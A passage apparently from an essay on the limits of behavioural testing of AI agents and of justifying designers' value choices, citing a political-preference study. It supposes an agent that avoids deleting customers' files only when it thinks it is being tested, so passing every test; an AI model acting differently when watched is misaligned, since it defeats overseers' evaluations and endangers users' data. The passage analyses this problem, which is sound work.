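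However, tests cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. Suppose one agent never deletes a customer's files without permission, and another holds back only when it believes someone is testing it. If the second agent recognizes every test, both will get the same score. As with heads and heals, any set of results fits more than one rule. A theory of justification doesn't solve this problem, because the second agent could also give good reasons for leaving files alone. The reply is therefore right that an agent's stated reasons can't replace evidence about what it does.

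The reply is less convincing about the designers' own choices. They have to decide what counts as good behaviour before they can test for it, and people often disagree about that. Mazeika and colleagues had to make this decision when they tried to replace a model's political preferences with better ones. They trained the model on the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, based on US census data, which reduced its political bias. But people in other countries use the system too, and a user in Kenya could reasonably ask the developers to defend choosing an assembly of Americans. Behavioural tests can't justify that choice, because they only show whether the model now matches the assembly.
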